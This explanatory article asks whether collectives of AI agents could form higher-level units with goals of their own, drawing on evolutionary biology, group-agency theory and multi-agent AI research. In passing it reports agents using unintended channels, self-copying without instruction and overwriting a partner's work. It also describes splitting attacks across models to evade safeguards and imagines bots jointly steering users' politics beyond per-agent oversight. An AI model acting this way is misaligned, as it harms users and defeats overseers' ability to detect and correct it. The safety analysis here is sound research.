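# Could collectives of AI agents become a higher-level unit with its own interests?

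## Background: AI agents, collectives and the question

An AI agent is a running AI model that takes many steps to carry out a task, such as repairing a fault in a program or ordering parts from a supplier. A collective is a set of agents whose actions depend on one another through messages, shared resources or shared rewards. Suppose a thousand agents each do part of a large job. Could the group itself want something, in addition to what its members want, and could that be a goal that nobody gave to any member?

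Individual organisms have combined into higher-level units several times in the history of life. Cells that once lived alone became parts of bodies, and insects became parts of colonies. Bodies and colonies now have interests of their own, at least in the biologist's sense that they reproduce with more or less success. Whether AI agents could form such units depends partly on what the agents are like, and in some respects they are very different from cells or bees.

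### What an agent is and what it remembers

An AI agent is built around a model. Training fixes the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can load them onto many computers at once, and each running copy is called an instance. An agent is an instance together with the software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running commands or sending messages.

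Running another copy of an AI model costs very little compared with training it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats easy duplication as a basic fact about AI because it lets a developer spread the cost of one training run over millions of instances. Hardware limits how many copies can run at once. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in its series *Economic impact of AI* that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million simultaneous agents on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open models.

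All instances of a model share what training put into the weights, but not what happens afterwards. In most present systems the weights stay fixed while an agent works, and its record of the task sits in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take in at once. An agent repairing a program on one machine has no information about another instance on a different machine unless a message or a file connects them. The record is lost when the run ends unless the software saves it. To preserve information between runs, developers use notes, logs and searchable stores that a later run can read. Other agents can read them too, so one agent's experience can shape another's behaviour without any change to the weights.

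Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, that an operator can copy an agent's memory as exactly as its code, and can start, halt and resume instances as needed. Ten copies of an agent made halfway through a job would have the same memories up to that point and then continue separately. This has no counterpart among animals, since even identical twins share genes but not memories.

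Agents come into contact in several ways. The simplest is the assigned team, in which a person or a coordinating program divides a job among agents. These teams don't always work well. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes an exchange in which a coding agent warned its partner that a planned edit would conflict with its own work. The partner acknowledged the warning and overwrote the code anyway. Zhu, a researcher on the project, had expected agents that could converse in English to coordinate more closely, but he found the opposite.

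Agents can also interact without belonging to any team. Agents from two companies, or from one company but working for different people, may edit the same files. The trade-press article *When AI Agents Clash* describes how Anthropic's researchers put three Claude agents on one software project with mutually incompatible instructions. In a market, agents need not communicate directly, because prices and auctions make each agent's actions depend on the others'. Social platforms and shared channels bring together agents with different owners, which *Agents of Chaos* identifies as a source of coordination failures. Some agents also find channels that nobody intended them to have, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 incident.

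### The biological precedent

Biologists use the term "transition in individuality" for a change in which units that once reproduced on their own become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Rainey (2023) lists the usual examples in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Genes came together in chromosomes. Two free-living microbes merged into the complex cell, the kind found in every plant and animal. Single cells gave rise to bodies, and some animals, including ants and honeybees, gave rise to colonies. Rainey compares the results to nested Russian dolls. A honeybee colony contains bees, which contain cells, which contain chromosomes.

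The obstacle each time is defection, which here means behaviour that benefits a part at the expense of the larger unit. Natural selection still acts on the parts after they join a group. A part that puts its resources into copying itself leaves more copies inside the group than a part that works for the group, and if nothing stops this, the group fills up with members that contribute little. The group may then fail, but the prospect of failure does not keep selection from favouring defectors in the meantime.

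*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) describes how conflict takes different forms at different levels. Within a genome, some stretches of DNA insert extra copies of themselves, and some genes get into more than the expected half of the eggs or sperm. Within the complex cell, the descendants of the engulfed microbe keep some of their own genes, whose interests can diverge from those of the genes in the nucleus. In most species these genes are inherited from only one parent, which limits the conflict. In bodies, the defectors are cancer cells. In colonies of ants, bees and wasps, they are often workers that lay their own eggs, and other workers may prevent them from doing so.

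In some collectives, defection became a problem only later. The earliest bodies were small clusters of genetically identical cells, and Bourke accepts that these cells had no conflicting interests. Cancer became a danger as bodies grew and mutations accumulated. He thinks the first insect colonies had conflicts from the start because they were families rather than clones. At first sight, a thousand AI agents running on the same model look much more like a clone than a family.

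### How the question reached AI

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety brought much of this biology into the discussion of AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that companies and armies would produce many varieties of agent, copy the ones that did well and drop the rest, and that this is enough for natural selection to operate. Most of the paper concerns selfish agents that displace people, but one section discusses groups. There he observed that a system can work against the purpose of whoever set it up even when its parts do as they are told. His example was the United States government, which in 2010 paid for one campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese and another urging them to eat less saturated fat. He also noted that members of a group can share a goal and still produce an outcome that none of them wants. He concluded that "steering an AI agent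 is not the same as steering the system".

That is a weaker claim than saying the system has a goal. Drivers can produce a traffic jam that none of them wants, but no one thinks the jam has a goal. Hendrycks's proposed remedy comes closer to describing a collective with a goal. He suggested that cooperating AIs, with human help, might form a "Leviathan" to restrain the selfish ones. This coalition would itself be a powerful collective, and he listed collusion and concentrated power among its risks.

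Hammond and colleagues state the stronger claim directly in a section on what they call emergent agency. They separate capabilities that only the group has from goals that only the group has. Their main example is the termite mound. One termite cannot build a mound, and it would be odd to say it aims to, but we can predict the colony's behaviour very well by assuming that the colony has that aim. This was their only section on risks without a case study. As of February 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, although simple robots modelled on termites had already built structures without central control.

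Several groups took up the subject in 2026, with different concerns. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) consider the possibility that simpler agents might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals distinct from those of any member, and they propose a mathematical test for when a group counts as one agent. Genewein and colleagues (2026) expect that "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, could arise by design or out of markets in AI services. They see this mainly as a route to greater intelligence, but leave open whether a collective of near-identical language models would gain much from working together, because human groups benefit a good deal from the differences between their members.

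The biologists are mainly concerned with reproduction. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn of AI systems that undergo Darwinian evolution, either under human breeders or in an open environment where nobody chooses which systems reproduce. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry, who helped create the theory of major transitions, fears a transition in which evolving AI replaces or dominates humanity. But this could happen without agents merging into a larger unit. Rainey instead considers a merger between people and the AI systems they depend on.

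The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled AI evolution would be a grave threat but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it is. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that breeders can also go wrong, because they judge a complex system by its behaviour and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, though they conceded that this copying is not yet a result of evolution. For the timescale, they relied on the precautionary principle and on what they called converging "intuition", which supports regulating early but is little evidence of when such evolution might begin.

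### What tests on single agents can miss

A goal that exists only at the level of the group is a safety problem because nobody would find it by examining the members individually. Hammond and colleagues imagine a social network whose moderation bots each have a modest job, such as raising engagement or filtering out unwelcome posts. Together the bots shift users' political views in one direction, so steadily that an observer could best predict the bots' behavior by assuming this was their goal. An inspector who checked each bot separately would find nothing wrong. Examining each model's internals might not help either, because methods for finding a goal inside one network may not work for a goal spread across many.

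The example is invented. The corresponding point about capabilities has better support, because people can already get past individual models' safeguards by splitting a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps and giving them to different models. But the harmful goal there is the human attacker's, and the models only supply the means.

A second kind of failure is easy to confuse with a group-level goal. If a thousand instances share a flaw in their weights, they may all misbehave together, which will look like a conspiracy from outside. A good enough test of one instance could still catch the flaw. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) counts three recent incidents as importantly multi-agent and warns that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. This warning may reflect both kinds of failure. When Hammond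 and colleagues wrote, the only security tests they knew of for leading models covered individual systems. Studies such as Anthropic's have begun to change that.

### Coordination, collective agency and selection

People who worry about AI collectives tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The first is that the agents coordinate, meaning that their actions fit together, as when each takes a different part of a job and none undoes the others' work. This is the easiest claim to check, and coordination can fail even under good conditions. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, study failures among language-model agents in a setting where an agent loses nothing by helping. Coordination is also weak evidence about the group's goals, since a team may just be carrying out its owner's plan.

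A stronger claim is that the group behaves as one agent. A group has collective agency when treating it as a single goal-directed agent predicts its behaviour well. Its members don't need a shared aim or a leader. Jørgensen and colleagues mention jazz musicians improvising together and the buyers and sellers in a market, who want opposite things. A group that passes this test may still be pursuing a goal that a person assigned to it, so passing doesn't establish that the goal is new.

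The claim that a group is a unit of selection is different again. It requires groups to vary, pass on their traits and leave more or fewer descendant groups because of those traits. Honeybee colonies do this, which makes them Darwinian individuals. An automated corporation could act as one agent for decades and never meet this condition, because it leaves no offspring. Even individual language models do not obviously meet it today. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes current AI systems as showing "persistence without descent": developers retrain them and keep the improvements, but the systems do not reproduce independently. A group can also be a unit of selection without acting as one agent. Rainey's 2023 paper describes mats of microbes growing around reeds in a pond, where cells from a surviving mat recolonise the reed of a dead one. Once this happens,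 selection can act on whole mats, even before the cells have evolved any means of acting together.

The word "interests" means different things in these claims. A unit of selection has an interest in its own reproductive success, while a group with collective agency has an interest in the goal its behaviour serves. Neither amounts to welfare, which requires that things can go well or badly for the group itself, as they can for a person. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) makes the related point that a union of humans and AI, even if it had become an evolutionary individual, would need further organisation to count as a single mind.

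## When a group counts as one agent with interests

People often describe groups as single agents. A newspaper may report that a country wants lower tariffs, and readers can predict quite a lot from that even if few people in the country hold exactly that view. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have each proposed tests for when such descriptions are accurate. The tests measure different things, so a collective of AI agents could pass one and fail another.

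### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues begin with a causal game, which is a diagram of several agents' decisions, the chance events and the quantity each agent tries to maximise, with arrows showing what affects what. They then draw a simpler diagram in which one agent replaces several. They change something in the detailed diagram, such as the payoff for some outcome, make the matching change in the simple one, and check whether both give the same results. If the results agree for every change, the simple diagram is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. The group then counts as a collective agent if the single agent that replaces it chooses rationally in pursuit of some goal. The changes are essential because a goal is visible mainly in how behaviour adjusts to different circumstances.

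Their first example is a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The program has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest, so it maximises predicted reward rather than actual reward. The critic's only goal is to predict rewards accurately, whether they are high or low.

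Suppose one action earns a reward 80% of the time and another 30% of the time. The critic's most accurate predictions are then 0.8 and 0.3, and the actor takes the first action. If the odds reverse, the most accurate predictions reverse too, and the actor switches. The pair behaves like a single agent that maximises reward, although neither part does so. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this holds for all such odds in a one-step version of the problem. The proof also settled a puzzle about an existing method for finding incentives. The method had suggested that neither part had any reason to influence the state of the world that produces the reward, although the system as a whole clearly does. Engineers build these systems to earn reward, so the goal is unsurprising here, but someone who inspected the two parts separately would miss it.

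Agents with the same goal don't necessarily form a collective agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can settle on 0, because if either switched alone, the payoff would fall to nothing. If each agent instead assumes that the other will respond to its choice, they both choose 1 and count as one agent. Whether two copies of an AI model with identical instructions count as one agent therefore depends heavily on how each copy reasons about the other.

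Jørgensen and colleagues also proved a result that rules out collective agency in some cases. Suppose each member follows a fixed policy, which may react to what the member observes but does not change when the payoffs or the other members' policies change. Then an agent that stands in for those members can be at most trivially an agent, provided the simple diagram keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. A thousand bots running unchangeable rules would satisfy the condition on policies, but agents that learn as they work would not, so the result gives little reassurance about the collectives that people worry about most. Jørgensen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards a theory of when collective agency emerges.

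Real groups will seldom match a single agent exactly, so the researchers also measured how close the match can be. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. A citizen with preferences $a$, $b$ and $d$ gets the utility $aq - bq^2 - dQ^2$, where $q$ is the pollution of the citizen's own country and $Q$ is the world total. Citizens therefore gain from some pollution at home and lose from pollution everywhere. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. They then tried to predict the pollution levels with a model that treated each country as a single agent, and compared its predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would not change.

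| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves: payments reward honest reporting, and the country maximises its citizens' total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median: the country adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: one citizen, chosen by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The result for the first rule was bound to be good. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a formula of the same shape, so the country is an agent of the kind in the model, and the remaining error comes from imperfect learning. The median rule has no such guarantee, which makes its 88.6% more interesting. The failure under a random dictator is a bit misleading, because the country behaves exactly like an agent with the dictator's goals, but the model had no information about who the dictator was. Whether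 a group looks like an agent can therefore depend on what the observer knows about it.

### Groups that contradict themselves

Voting can also leave a group with inconsistent judgements, a problem central to Christian List and Philip Pettit's philosophical theory of group agency. Suppose three AI agents review a software release. They have agreed to stop it if it contains a security flaw or fails its tests, and not otherwise. Each agent reasons correctly from its own findings, and they settle every question by majority vote.

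| | Security flaw? | Failed tests? | Stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The group has concluded that there is no flaw, that the tests are fine, and that it should stop the release anyway. No member holds all three views. Pettit gives a case with the same structure in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, where three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial. A majority rejects each of the two possible grounds, but a majority still votes for the retrial.

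This is the discursive dilemma. Robert Sugden's review *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012) credits List and Pettit with generalising it beyond majority voting in a 2002 paper. They proved that no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any consistent views from the members, counts all members equally, and decides each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

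To be consistent, a group has to give up one of these conditions. The three reviewers could vote only on the flaw and the tests, then derive the conclusion from those votes. The release would go ahead, although two of the three think it should not. List and Pettit see this as a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right. Its judgement on the release differs from the majority's, and another group whose members had identical views could reach the opposite judgement by using a different procedure.

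Critics reply that members can exploit the procedure. If Agent A wants to stop the release, it can falsely report that the tests failed. That makes two votes for failed tests, so the group stops the release because of a belief that only one member holds. This belief would puzzle someone who treated the group as a single reasoner, but knowing what Agent A wanted explains it. For AI agents, the dilemma also depends on what the members have seen. Three copies of a model that had read the same files would usually vote alike and never face the dilemma, but they might if they had read different files.

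### Cooperation and conflict

A group can pass a behavioural test while its members work against each other, as buyers and sellers do in a market. Such a group would fail a test that the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed in *Beyond society* (2009). They suggested that what makes something an organism is nearly unanimous cooperation among its parts, with very little conflict.

Strassmann treats cooperation and conflict as two separate scales, explaining in the Rice University press release *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009) that the opposite of high cooperation is the absence of cooperation, not conflict. This gives four classes. Organisms have high cooperation and low conflict, societies have a lot of both, competitors have conflict without much cooperation, and simple groups have little of either. By this standard, a honeybee colony counts as an organism, but a city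 doesn't because it contains too much conflict, however much cooperation it needs to keep running. A thousand AI agents working on unrelated jobs would be a simple group, and their lack of conflict would not be evidence that they formed a unit.

Under this definition, the parts of an organism don't have to touch, be closely related or even belong to one species. Queller and Strassmann (2016), in *Problems of multi-species organisms*, count an aphid as one organism with the bacteria that live inside it and make essential amino acids for it. They don't count a fish as one organism with the crustacean that destroys its tongue and then sits in the tongue's place. The fish seems to feed normally, but the two reproduce separately, and the crustacean damages the fish's tissue and stunts its growth. Interacting in many ways isn't enough to make the parts one organism, since a malaria parasite also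 interacts in many ways with the person it infects.

Queller and Strassmann distinguish organisms from Darwinian individuals. They define an organism as a product of selection whose parts have come to work towards the same end. An engineered team of AI agents could have the same harmony without that history, and the test would then describe the team correctly but be little help in predicting whether the harmony will last. *Contextual organismality*, a paper in evolutionary biology, makes the related criticism that placing a group at one point on the chart treats it as static, when ecological conditions can strengthen or dissolve it. This matters for AI collectives because their operators can change the members, instructions and rewards in an afternoon.

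Another problem is where to draw the boundary. A liver's cells cooperate closely and have little conflict, but we don't think of a liver as an organism. *The social organism* gives a later definition that addresses this by requiring that an organism not be part of anything larger that is equally unified. By that standard, a well-run team of agents inside an equally well-run automated company would be an organ of the company.

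### Information that no member has

Tests from information theory require less knowledge of what the members want. Suppose two agents each toss a coin, and the group wins if the coins match. Seeing one coin gives you no information about whether the group has won, and seeing both settles it. Information that is available only from the parts together is called synergistic. If both agents instead reported the same coin, either report would do, and the information would be redundant. Information that only one agent supplies is unique to that agent. For two agents, the decomposition is:

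joint information = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about the outcome of interest. Ordinary information measures supply only three equations for the four unknowns, so a researcher must choose among several conflicting definitions of redundancy before calculating synergy. Whether the behaviour counts as emergent therefore depends on that definition, as well as on what the researcher counts as a part and which outcome they choose to predict.

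Christoph Riedl had already applied the idea to language models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). In his experiment, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent reacts the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so the agents have to behave differently from one another. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 with an invented personality for each agent, and 200 with both personalities and a prompt to think about what the other agents might do.

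One of his measures takes how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts the sum of how well each member's guess predicts that next error. A positive score means the group's current error predicts more than that sum. Scores were positive on average in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant result, which is no more than chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups.

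The prompt to think about others had a clearer effect. The joint behaviour of three agents reliably predicted where the group was heading only in that condition. Further analysis traced this mostly to pairs of agents aligning with the group's overall error, rather than to anything that required all three. Still, success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with both did better. This fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different roles, but the evidence comes from one guessing game.

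Synergy is poor evidence of a group-level goal. The groups with plain instructions showed synergy but did not settle into any stable pattern, and Riedl notes that such structure also appears in very simple systems, including the spread of contagion. The measure can also miss a collective agent. According to Riedl and Rosas, perfectly synchronised clones can supply only redundant information. A thousand copies of a model pursuing one goal in lockstep would be very easy to predict as a single agent but would show no synergy.

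### Towards a theory for every level

None of these tests explains how the goals of a group arise from the goals of its members. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this is a serious gap. In *Hierarchical Agency*, written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, he considers systems in which it is useful to see agents on at least two levels, a superagent and the subagents that compose it. A corporation and its staff are such a system, but a random crowd isn't, because we can predict it better from individual behaviour and the physics of moving bodies. Kulveit says there is still no good mathematics for such systems. He wants a theory that uses the same kind of object at every level, so that a superagent can itself be part of something larger, and that is expressive enough to describe what agents at each level believe and want. The superagent doesn't have to be more powerful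 than its subagents; a village chess club, for example, may have modest aims while its members have much richer ones.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, has called for a "scale-free" theory of agency, in which the same principles apply to the parts of one mind, a whole person and an organisation. He pictures an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that have found a way to make decisions together. If a coalition simply adds up what its members say they want, a member can gain by exaggerating. The standard picture of a rational agent, with one fixed set of preferences, leaves out this problem. A lasting coalition needs procedures that make honesty worthwhile, and Agent A's false report about the software tests shows what can happen without them.

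One objection to scale-free theories is that scale matters. Ants in a colony cooperate largely because selection acts on the colony as a whole, and a theory that ignored this would not predict where cooperation stops. Both proposals are still closer to research programmes than to tests, because neither yet gives a procedure that someone could apply to a log of a thousand agents' actions.

### Three kinds of interest

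A group can have an interest in a goal, in reproduction or in its own welfare, and it can have one of these without the others. The actor-critic pair has an interest in reward but none in reproduction, since it leaves no descendants. Rainey's microbial mats have an interest in reproduction but none in reward.

Bourke holds that individuality evolves to the extent that the parts' interests in inclusive fitness coincide. Inclusive fitness counts an individual's effect on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. A worker bee that raises her sisters may therefore serve both her own reproductive interest and the colony's.

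If a group has both kinds of interest, they can conflict. Suppose a company's AI agents aim to complete a project and then shut themselves down. Finishing the project and shutting down would achieve their goal but end the group. If companies copied the teams that stayed in operation longest, selection would favour teams that put off finishing, whatever their developers had intended.

Being an agent may not be enough to have welfare, since many philosophers think that only something conscious can have it. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2016) used a theory that links consciousness to integrated information to argue tentatively that group agents lack conscious experience. If he is right, a company can have goals, and its employees can suffer, without the company suffering. In later work comparing group agents with AI, List (2021) allowed that conscious AI systems might deserve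 a stronger moral status, but he considered the possibility very hypothetical. Riedl warns against reading synergy as a sign of consciousness.

Welfare could in principle exist without coherent goals or reproduction. A delirious person can suffer while pursuing no coherent goal, and a mule can suffer although it will almost certainly never have offspring. The same might conceivably be true of a group, but nobody has shown that any actual group has welfare. The goal a collective's behaviour serves matters most for safety, and a collective without welfare could still pursue a dangerous goal.

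### Is every group an agent?

It is perhaps too easy to attribute a goal to a group, because for any record of behaviour, someone can invent a goal that the behaviour served perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that if an agent is equally satisfied with every outcome, then whatever it does is rational, so even a rock or a traffic jam would count as an agent. Describing something this way fits any behaviour, so it doesn't help us predict what the thing will do. They therefore require that an agent's behaviour change in at least some circumstances.

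That still leaves a lot of freedom in how to describe a group. *A phylogeny of agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a fully automated AI firm that one observer could model as a market, another as a system for making predictions and a third as a maximiser of some quantity. The post concludes that the same firm could be aligned with human wishes under one description and misaligned under another.

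The best reply to the objection is that we should treat a group as an agent only if doing so predicts its behaviour better than modelling the members one by one. What looks like a group mind may be only individual members arguing with one another. *Accounting for groups* examined how a powerful international regulatory board reached its judgements and found departures from List and Pettit's conditions that were easy to explain member by member.

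Taken literally, though, this standard is too strict, because no group model can predict better than a perfect model of every member and how the members affect each other. In the pollution simulation, the model of the 1,000 citizens was correct by construction, and the country model only had to predict better than a guess that nothing would change. A fair comparison would give both models the same limited data and computing power. The group model can then predict better, just as a company's prices are often easier to predict from its interest in profit than from the personalities of its staff.

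The contest should also include situations that are new to both models. Suppose an investigator blocked one of the ways in which the imaginary moderation bots together push users' political views in one direction. If the bots are just doing their separate jobs, the push should weaken. But other bots might change their behaviour in ways that restored it. That would be strong evidence of a collective agent if the model that gives the group a political goal had predicted which bots would change, and modelling each bot separately had not.

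## How separate organisms became parts of a larger one

A honeybee colony forages, defends itself and reproduces as a unit, though nobody designed it. Evolutionary biologists can explain in some detail how natural selection produces such units from members whose interests once diverged, and why it rarely does. Their explanation is a set of conditions, so we can ask whether AI agents meet them too.

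### From a list of events to a theory

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry looked for one problem that recurs whenever separate units become parts of a larger one. The problem is how the larger unit survives when selection favors selfish parts. An older way of telling the history of life, by contrast, goes through the ages of fishes, amphibians and reptiles in turn and needs a new explanation for each.

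As *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* recounts, their list also included changes in how living things pass on hereditary information, such as the shift from RNA to DNA and the origin of sex. David Queller remarked that the theory was two books in one, one about inheritance and the other about cooperation. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) kept both themes but no longer counted sex as a separate transition.

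In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) counted only events that produced a new kind of individual as major transitions, and they set two conditions. First, the members must depend on one another, so that those that could once reproduce by themselves can now do so only as part of the group. Second, conflict inside the group must have become negligible, so that the group behaves as if it were maximising its own reproductive success. Both conditions apply to a particular group. For a lion, the test of dependence is whether its cells can reproduce without one another. A male lion also needs a lioness to mate with, zebras to eat and grass to feed the zebras, but those needs don't make the savannah an individual.

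Bourke divides each transition into three stages, which can overlap. In the formation stage, separate individuals begin to live as a group. Cells may clump together to escape predators, or insects may share a nest worth defending. *How multicellularity may have evolved without direct benefits* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) describes a mathematical model which suggests that such advantages aren't always necessary, because groups in a patchy environment can spread by escaping competition. In the maintenance stage, something has to stop defectors from taking over. In the transformation stage, members specialise and the simple group becomes a complex one. West and colleagues treat the last two stages as a single step, which they think biologists understand much less well than the formation of groups.

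### Unions of relatives and unions of unlike partners

Queller called transitions "fraternal" when the members are relatives of the same kind, as in bodies and insect colonies, and "egalitarian" when they are unrelated and different, as in the complex cell. Relatives gain at first from sheer numbers and divide the labour later. Partners of different kinds already have different abilities, so each can immediately supply something the other lacks. *The first major transition* (2026) suggests that egalitarian transitions are more common, but its count relies on mutually beneficial partnerships between species, many of which West and colleagues would not accept as complete transitions.

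Kinship does most of the work of controlling conflict among relatives. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states that selection favours helping when

$rB > C$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper, $B$ is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and $r$ is their relatedness. A young bee might stay to raise siblings or leave to have offspring of her own. If her mother mated with only one male, her relatedness to her siblings averages 0.5, the same as to her offspring, so staying pays as soon as she can raise slightly more siblings than offspring. If every sibling had a different father, the average would be 0.25 and she would have to raise more than twice as many.

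This may explain two findings by West and colleagues. Complex bodies evolved only where cells stayed together after dividing, which makes the group a clone, and insect colonies with permanent workers evolved only where the parents were monogamous for life or reproduced asexually. Honeybee queens now mate with many males, but that began after the workers could no longer live alone.

Biologists disagree about how much conflict remained under these conditions. Jacobus Boomsma has argued that it played almost no part in the origin of either bodies or colonies, because a helper gains as much genetically from raising siblings as from raising offspring. Bourke disagrees about colonies, because a worker may also be able to mate and replace the queen. The new queen would then raise offspring instead of siblings, and her relatedness to either is 0.5. But the other workers would now be raising nieces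 and nephews, to whom their relatedness is only 0.25 or 0.375. In a clone the corresponding values are all 1, so it makes no genetic difference to any cell which cells become eggs. Boomsma replies that these colonies evolved only from families already closed to outside mates. Bourke doubts that anyone has established this, and he notes that bumblebee workers still have the organ in which queens store sperm.

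Partners of different species can't rely on kinship to keep them cooperating. Szathmáry names fairness in reproduction as their main safeguard, meaning that neither partner multiplies at the other's expense. The surest way to achieve this is for both to reproduce together. A bacterium that passes only from a mother aphid to her young can leave more descendants only by helping aphids reproduce. It also helps if all the bacteria in one aphid are clones, since otherwise a strain that contributed nothing could live off the others. Where hosts acquire new partners each generation, they may use sanctions instead. Bean plants and their relatives give more resources to root bacteria that supply more nitrogen, and some squid expel luminous bacteria that fail to glow. Sanctions can sustain much cooperation, but West and colleagues doubt that they suppress competition enough to turn the partners into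 a single organism.

In both routes, the parts exist before the whole. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey adds a third route, in which a lineage generates a new part from within itself and its descendants inherit that part as a component of a larger unit. So far this is a proposal about what could happen, and few biological examples come close.

### Selection between groups and within them

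How can cooperation spread if defectors do better in every group? An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s answers this by splitting evolutionary change into two parts. Let $p_i$ be the share of cooperators in group $i$, and $w_i$ the average number of offspring per member of that group. A bar marks the average over the whole population, and $\Delta$ means the change in one generation. For groups of equal size, the form in *The Price Equation Program* amounts to

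$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{p} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, p_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta p_i)$

The covariance is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. The other term is the average change within groups, weighted by how many offspring each group leaves.

Suppose one group of ten has 8 cooperators and another has 2. Each member has, on average, 1 offspring plus 3 times the fraction of its group that cooperates, except that cooperators have 0.5 fewer. Offspring resemble their parents.

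| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.54 |
| Offspring per defector | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| Total offspring | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 23.2 (77.3%) | 2.2 (14.7%) | 25.4 (56.4%) |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises from 50% to 56.4% overall. Most cooperators live in the more productive group, so the average cooperator has more offspring than the average defector (last column).

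The two groups average 3 and 1.5 offspring per member, each 0.75 from the overall mean of 2.25. Their shares of cooperators are each 0.3 from the mean of 0.5, so the between-group term is 0.75 × 0.3 = +0.225. Inside a group, the weighted change in the share of cooperators equals $p(1-p)$ times the fitness difference between cooperators and defectors. In both groups this is 0.16 × −0.5, so the within-group term is −0.08. Adding the two terms gives 0.145, and dividing by the mean of 2.25 offspring gives the rise of 6.4 percentage points.

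Suppose that each defector suffers a penalty of 0.4, as it might if other members destroyed some of its eggs. Defectors keep an advantage of only 0.1, so the within-group term shrinks to −0.016. The between-group term rises to +0.261, because the penalty falls mostly on the group that has more defectors. Cooperators now reach 62.0%. But the population produces 41 offspring instead of 45, and the example makes the penalty look better than it otherwise would by assuming that members can impose it without reducing their own reproduction.

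The success of cooperators depends heavily on how they are distributed between groups. If all ten cooperators were in one group and all ten defectors in the other, the cooperators' share would rise to 77.8%, but with five cooperators in each group it would fall to 44.4%. The population would have 45 offspring in every case. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that, in general, when like individuals group together, groups become more uniform and differ more from one another, which leaves less variation within groups for selection to act on.

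Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. Each cooperator adds 0.3 to the fitness of all ten members of its group, including itself, so $B$ is 3, and $C$ is 0.5. Relatedness within the groups, counting each member as its own groupmate, is 0.36 in the original example, 1 when the types are separate and 0 when the groups are identical. In the original example, 0.36 × 3 is greater than 0.5, so cooperation spreads. *Price's equation made clear* concludes that kin selection and group selection are two ways of describing one process, and that decades of argument between their supporters were largely unnecessary.

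Satisfying Hamilton's rule isn't enough for a transition. If the benefit in the example were 30 instead of 3, cooperators would spread much faster, but the within-group term would still be −0.08. West and colleagues hold that a greater benefit from cooperation can't make up for low relatedness, because it makes cooperation more successful without removing the conflict inside the group. *The purpose of adaptation* states more exactly that selection within groups must be absent for natural selection to raise average group fitness by the full amount that genetic variation among groups allows.

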